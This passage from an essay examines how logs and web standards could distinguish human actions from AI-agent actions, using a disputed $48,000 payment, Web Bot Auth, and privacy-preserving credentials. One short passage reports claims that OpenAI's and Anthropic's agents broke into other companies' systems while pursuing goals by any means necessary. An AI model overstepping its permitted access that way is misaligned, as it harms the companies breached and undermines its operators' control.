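Even though Ben is ten times as careless, the agent is still about 20 times as likely to have sent the payment, so the probability that Ben sent it is roughly 5%. Evidence about Ben himself could easily outweigh the call volumes, for example if supplier 3318 belonged to his brother or his laptop had connected to the payment service at 02:13. Many US states require "clear and convincing" evidence for a civil fraud claim, which is a higher standard than more likely than not.

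Ben could also use the deleted traces against the company, because they might have cleared him. If the company lost them after it had started to suspect him, he could ask the judge to let the jury hear about the loss.

The company may be able to dismiss Ben without proving its case in court. Most US employers can dismiss staff without proving misconduct. English law requires a fair reason, but an employer can sometimes dismiss a whole group when it can't identify the culprit. In *Parr v Whitbread* (1990), £4,600 disappeared from a shop and four employees had an equal opportunity to take it. A tribunal found it fair to dismiss all four because the employer had investigated properly and had reasonable grounds to suspect each of them. That decision would be hard to apply to svc-payments, because two of the suspects are programs and Ben is the least likely of the known users by the company's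 own figures.

Ben would be in much more danger if the agent had been using a key in his name. The payment service's engineer could truthfully certify that the log was working properly, and Ben would have to explain why it showed his name when the agent had acted. The subpostmasters faced the same task, and Fujitsu held most of the evidence they needed.

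## Should systems tell apart human, agent and agent on a human's behalf?

Systems could record whether a person acted, an agent acted alone, or an agent acted on a person's behalf, so that Ben isn't blamed for a payment the agent made. Few people object to this inside companies, where Booth and colleagues want access controls that can "distinguish between agent and human identities". On the open web it is contentious, because some website operators would rather keep agents out and a label on an agent can reveal a good deal about the person using it.

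### Where the lines fall

A system can classify an action as human, agent or agent on a human's behalf if it records who chose the details, such as the supplier and the amount, and whose request the action carried out.

- In a human action, a person chose the details and used software only to carry them out.
- When an agent acts on a human's behalf, it chooses at least some of the details while carrying out a particular person's request, and that request still stands.
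- When an agent acts alone, it chooses the details and no person has requested this task, so its principal is the organisation that runs it.

If Ben sent the $48,000 by hand, the action was human. If the agent sent it because Ana had asked, the agent acted on her behalf. If the agent sent it while running on its schedule, it acted alone. The nightly script fits none of these three labels because it makes no choices, so a practical log needs a fourth label for ordinary software.

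Suppose Ana approves every payment before the agent sends it. The agent still chose the details, so the label should be "agent for Ana", with her approval recorded separately. Labeling these payments "human" would hide the agent's part and leave Ana with all the blame.

An agent can also keep acting long after someone makes a request. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a procurement agent that manages orders for days or weeks while policies and approvals change. If Ana asks the invoice agent in May to pay a supplier every month, the June payment is on her behalf even if she is on holiday. If she leaves the company in June, the July payment isn't, because she no longer has authority to delegate. The agent should then stop, or continue for the company under the name of the agent's owner. A label set in May would be wrong by July, so the system has to determine the category for each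 action.

Ben might also use the agent's key to send a payment by hand. The credential points to the agent, but Ben chose the supplier and the amount. A system that labels actions by account will mislabel this payment, just as it will mislabel what the agent does when it logs in with Ana's password.

The most awkward case is a person who can't use a website without help. A blind customer may have an agent read out each page and click exactly where the customer says. The agent is then doing the job of a screen reader, and people regard a purchase made with a screen reader as the customer's own. Later, the customer may ask the same agent to find and book the cheapest train, which leaves the choice to the agent. The site receives much the same clicks both times. If it blocks both as agent traffic, it denies the customer access because they are blind.

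Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, points out that a bot may work for one user, a group, a company or several of these at once, and says "bot vs. human" is probably "an unhelpful binary". A third category, for agents acting on a human's behalf, helps when the bot works for one user but not when it works for a group. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, goes further in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). It sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them. On this view, sites should judge traffic by whether it is an attack or costs more than it brings in. That is a good argument about managing traffic, but it helps less when a customer disputes an order and the site needs to know who agreed to it.

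### The argument for a label

The case for recording the distinction needs four premises:

1. The label lets people assign responsibility where they otherwise couldn't.
2. Systems can make the label reliable.
3. Those who see the label won't misuse it.
4. The gain is greater than the loss of privacy.

### Responsibility

Arbel and colleagues argue that when an AI system causes harm, "Which AI Did It?" is the first question to answer before anyone can be held accountable. The case of the missing $48,000 supports their argument, because a reliable label would show whether the company might have a claim against the agent's vendor and whether it has any reason to question Ana.

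Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar problem for consumers. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. That agent deals with a booking agency's agent, which deals with an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents went wrong, or whom to ask for a refund.

However, courts often find someone responsible without knowing whether a human or an agent acted. The company is responsible to its bank and to the flooded bookshop no matter which of its users sent the payment. In Amazon's case against Perplexity, the judges treated the shopping assistant as a tool that its users operate. Mike Masnick, writing on Techdirt the next day, thought the hard part was working out which person had used the tool. Marking a log entry "agent" doesn't answer that question, because the label doesn't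 name a person.

The label is therefore less useful to outsiders than the premise implies. It is most useful for dividing a loss among a company, its staff and its vendor, but only if the record also names the agent's principal and owner.

### False labels and borrowed logins

On the web, the most developed way to label an agent is Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group has been standardising since October 2025. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own web domain. The agent signs each request with the private key and adds a header with the public key's location. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the details. As Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, the site no longer has to rely on the sender's own claim about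 who it is. A site that identifies agents by the user-agent string does have to rely on that claim, because any program can copy the string.

OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta started signing some requests from its Muse assistant around October 12, without announcing it, and that few had a signature by the end of the month.

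A valid signature is good evidence that a particular operator's agent sent the request, but a missing signature is evidence of very little. The working group's charter, in IETF's *WG Action* (2025), leaves out any method of telling bots that don't take part from clients that aren't bots. Tom Loosemore of the consultancy Public Digital explains that this would be hard because some agents work inside the customer's own browser or phone app, so the service receives the same cookies, account and device signals as it would from the customer. His *Know Your Agent* (2026) advises organisations to treat a valid login session as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a person acted.

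Some made-up numbers show how an optional label could mislead. Say a shop has 1,000 sessions a day, agents run 200 of them, and 40 of those agents sign their requests. That leaves 960 unsigned sessions, of which agents run 160:

`160 / 960 ≈ 17%`

If the shop records every unsigned session as human, about one in six of those records is wrong. It should record such sessions as "unknown". Arkose found that nearly all the agent sessions it classed as legitimate carried no verified identity, which suggests that the real share of wrong records could be larger.

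A customer who regrets buying a television might also falsely claim that an agent ordered it. Web Bot Auth wouldn't help the shop much, because the charter also leaves out authenticating the end user. The signature identifies the operator, but the shop must rely on the operator to say whether the agent was working for this customer, or for anyone at all. Even the link to the operator raised concern at a November 2025 IETF meeting, where Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can publish anyone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). A copied public key doesn't let an impostor sign anything, but it could confuse a site about whose agent it is dealing with.

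Loosemore suggests relying less on the label. If an agent provides evidence of who runs it and what its user allowed, the service should check that evidence and keep a record. For any important action, the service should also set a spending cap, ask the person to confirm again, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the result. These safeguards work even if the agent is posing as the customer. This is sound advice, and it weakens the case for making every agent declare itself, because a shop that confirms each large order with the customer has less need to know whether a person or an agent placed it.

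### What people do with the label

Websites have some good reasons to want to know when a visitor is an agent. Nottingham lists controlling heavy traffic, counting human readers accurately and checking that bots follow a site's rules, and finds none of these especially controversial. Flanagan adds that a site might serve an agent better if it knew it was dealing with one. A label can also make penalties more precise. In November, Cloudflare introduced a "Hashed User ID", which *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a way to act against one abusive user of a shared agent without blocking the others.

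The same information makes agents easier to block. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* said customers would be able to apply a security rule to all signed agents as a group, and Rijo reports that they can now block some agents only on pages with ads. Flanagan explains that sites have a commercial motive to block agents, because an agent that compares prices and buys without its user seeing an ad or an upgrade offer threatens some business models. Amazon has already blocked two such assistants. Sites could also show agents different content than they show people. Nottingham cites anecdotal evidence that sites more often withhold information, such as prices, from bots than give them extra.

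Public bodies, like shops, can have a motive to treat requests made through AI less favourably. Loosemore mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. An overworked council that could identify such objections might deal with them last, even though each came from a resident with a right to object.

Blocking agents that declare themselves gives agents a reason to hide, which makes the label less reliable. It is especially hard on small developers. Someone who runs an agent from a home computer may have no web domain to publish a key on, and a site that demands signatures would turn that agent away however well it behaved. Nottingham reports concern that such demands could concentrate the market in a few large firms. Tori Noble of the digital rights group EFF, in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack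 at the IETF* (2026), defends automated access to public information as a central value of a free and open internet.

Supporters of labels can reply that sites already block bots by network address, which also blocks everyone else using that address, so a signature at least makes blocking more accurate. Cloudflare also expects blocking to stop working once agents make up most of a site's traffic. It gives no date, but it may be right in the long run. For now, a large shop can afford to turn agents away, and the premise that nobody will misuse the label looks false for much of the commercial web.

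Inside a company, the agent label is more likely to be misused as an excuse. A manager may point to "invoice-agent" in the log without explaining who chose the agent's limits. Masnick makes a similar complaint about reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents went "rogue" when they broke into other companies' systems. He argues that the agents were following people's instructions to reach a goal by any means necessary. The word "rogue" draws attention away from whoever set the goal. A company can adopt AB 316's ban on blaming the AI as an internal rule by requiring every log entry that names an agent to name its owner too.

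### Following people through their agents

Flanagan considers what an observer could learn about people from their agents, such as someone who needs help with websites because of a disability, someone looking for a new contract without telling current clients, or someone managing a medical condition. Trackers and data brokers already draw conclusions from the sites people visit, but an agent's requests can reveal more. Visiting several airline websites shows an interest in flying, while a single request to an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and allows for a job interview the employer doesn't know about also reveals the person's health, budget and plans.

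Flanagan accepts that labelling software as an agent needn't identify its user, but worries about the extra information that services exchange to trust the agent. That information could let them connect one person's activities in different parts of life. Someone might be able to combine it all, even though no single airline or clinic needs all of it.

There is some evidence that companies would use such links. In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) examined the websites and apps of nine conversational AI services. Several of them passed conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with a persistent identifier for the user. The leaks came from the AI services, not from labels on agents, but they show that outside companies already receive private requests together with user identifiers. Those companies may not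 be told when a user objects to sharing. In *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing*, Rijo (2026) notes that two common agent protocols, MCP and A2A, have no field for privacy choices.

Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge much the same danger in their auditing design. Services can use the number that links every record of a job for investigators to track an agent, and by extension its user, across sites. When a job leaves a company, the attached audit data can reveal roughly how large the job is and who took part earlier, if only by pseudonym. Even a transparency log entry that contains only a fingerprint reveals that something happened at a certain time.

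Their main remedy is to give the user a different identifier at each service. The agent's provider could compute these from a secret that only it holds:

`identifier = keyed_hash(secret, "ana", "shop.example")`

A keyed hash turns its inputs into a code that nobody can recompute without the secret key. The shop gets the same code each time Ana's agent returns, so it can recognise or ban her. Her clinic gets a different code, so the two can't match their records by comparing codes. They may still match them by her delivery address or payment card. The codes also don't protect her privacy if the agent pastes her whole request into a form.

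Whether accountability is worth the remaining loss of privacy depends on the action. A bank has good reason to want a traceable record of a $48,000 payment, but there is almost nothing to gain from tracing a person who reads a public page about an illness. Flanagan suggests that a service may sometimes not need to identify the agent.

### Who learns what

A label in the company's own logs reveals the least to outsiders. The company records "ana via invoice-agent" and sends nothing new to the websites the agent visits. Web Bot Auth identifies the agent's operator to the site. It can be more specific, since Cloudflare describes helping each customer of AgentCore, a service for running agents, sign separately, but it still doesn't identify individual users. McGuinness's actor profile, which labels each party in a delegation token by type, comes closest to the three-way distinction. It also reveals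 the most, because the token includes a name or code for the person.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest encrypting the number that links a job's records so that only a chosen auditor can read it. Each service would see a different code for the same user, and the auditor could link the records after a dispute. This seems the best compromise for serious transactions, but thieves would have a reason to target the auditor, and the parties would have to agree on one they all trust.

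Eric Rescorla, who had pressed the Web Bot Auth group to define the problem before standardising a solution, has since proposed hiding the operator too. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a scheme in which a bot registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks, for example, that the operator is a registered company. The bot then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show the website that the anchor has approved it, without revealing which bot it is. The site issues a credential with a usage limit, so it can stop a bot that makes too many requests, but it can't link separate visits, keep a list of banned bots or audit what any one bot did. The anonymity is worth those limits when bots read public pages, but not when they make payments.

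Another approach is to prove that a person is present. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" in 2024. An issuer, such as a government, would check that someone is a real person and give them only one credential. The holder could prove their personhood to a website without revealing their name, and would appear under a different pseudonym at each site. If a site banned a pseudonym, the person behind it couldn't come back with a new one from the same issuer.

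Cloudflare and several browser makers are developing a related system called Private Access Control Tokens. A site that already knows a customer is human, perhaps from years of purchases, gives the customer's browser anonymous tokens to use at other sites. Search Engine Journal quotes Cloudflare as saying that the tokens prove "a human is in the loop" and that sites can't use them to track anyone. The partners have given no deployment date, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

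Proof of personhood instead separates agents with nobody behind them from everyone else. Ana could let her agent use her credential, so a site would learn that a person was behind the request but not whether she or the agent had clicked. That may be all a site selling concert tickets needs to know. But it wouldn't help the company explain its missing $48,000, because a person may have been involved in every version of events.

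| Design | What the website or service learns | Who could trace the action to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Label in internal logs | Nothing new | The company running the agent |
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator's agent is calling | The operator, from its own records |
| Actor profile in a token | The type of each party, and a name or code for it | The service, or the token's issuer if the token uses codes |
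| Auditor-only link with per-service identifiers | That the same user has come back | The auditor, with the provider's help |
| Anonymous bot credential | That an anchor has approved the agent | Nobody, from the credential alone |
| Personhood credential | That a real person is behind the request | Nobody, from the credential alone |

Cloudflare describes the choice as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". It also warns that tools that let people prove something can lead sites to require that proof. A site that accepts a token from an approved device may later refuse everyone without one, including people with old phones. Cloudflare suggests checking whether anyone can still build their own device and browser and use them to get onto the web. If they can't, it thinks work on these tools should stop.

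### Company systems and the open web

Inside one company, the argument for making the distinction is mostly sound. The company issues the credentials and runs the systems that check them, so it can refuse any request without a proper label. It has no commercial reason to block its own invoice agent, since the two don't compete. Privacy is less of a concern because the company already knows which of its staff deal with invoices. Some risk remains, because the same agent might handle an employee's question about sick leave, so the company should restrict who can read the prompts behind the labels. But for payments, it should routinely record all three categories, plus ordinary software.

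The case for a label that every site can read is much weaker on the web, where nobody controls both the agent and the site. Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026), in *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, call it naive to see agents simply as users, since agents stand between a person or organisation and the network. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) bases its "Intermediation Principle" on the same idea. The principle holds that the business relationship between users and sites, and each side's security duties, should survive when an agent comes between them. Cloudflare sells its services to websites and uses the principle mainly to argue that sites need better ways to recognise users and hold them accountable. Applied evenly, the principle would also limit websites. A newspaper that lets people read an article without giving their names has no more right to ask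 for a name when an agent fetches the article for them, but a bank that identifies customers before moving their money can fairly require identification when their agents make the request.

The $48,000 payment involves both settings, because the company's agent has to instruct a bank. The company can keep the full record, "ana via invoice-agent", in its own logs. In what it sends the bank, Kühlewind and Birkholz would let the company replace the chain of names with a meaningless reference number that only the company can look up. The bank would learn that an agent had acted for its customer, and in a dispute it could quote the number and ask who was behind it. To stop the company from changing its answer later, the bank could require it to register a fingerprint of the full record in an independent transparency log when it sends the payment.
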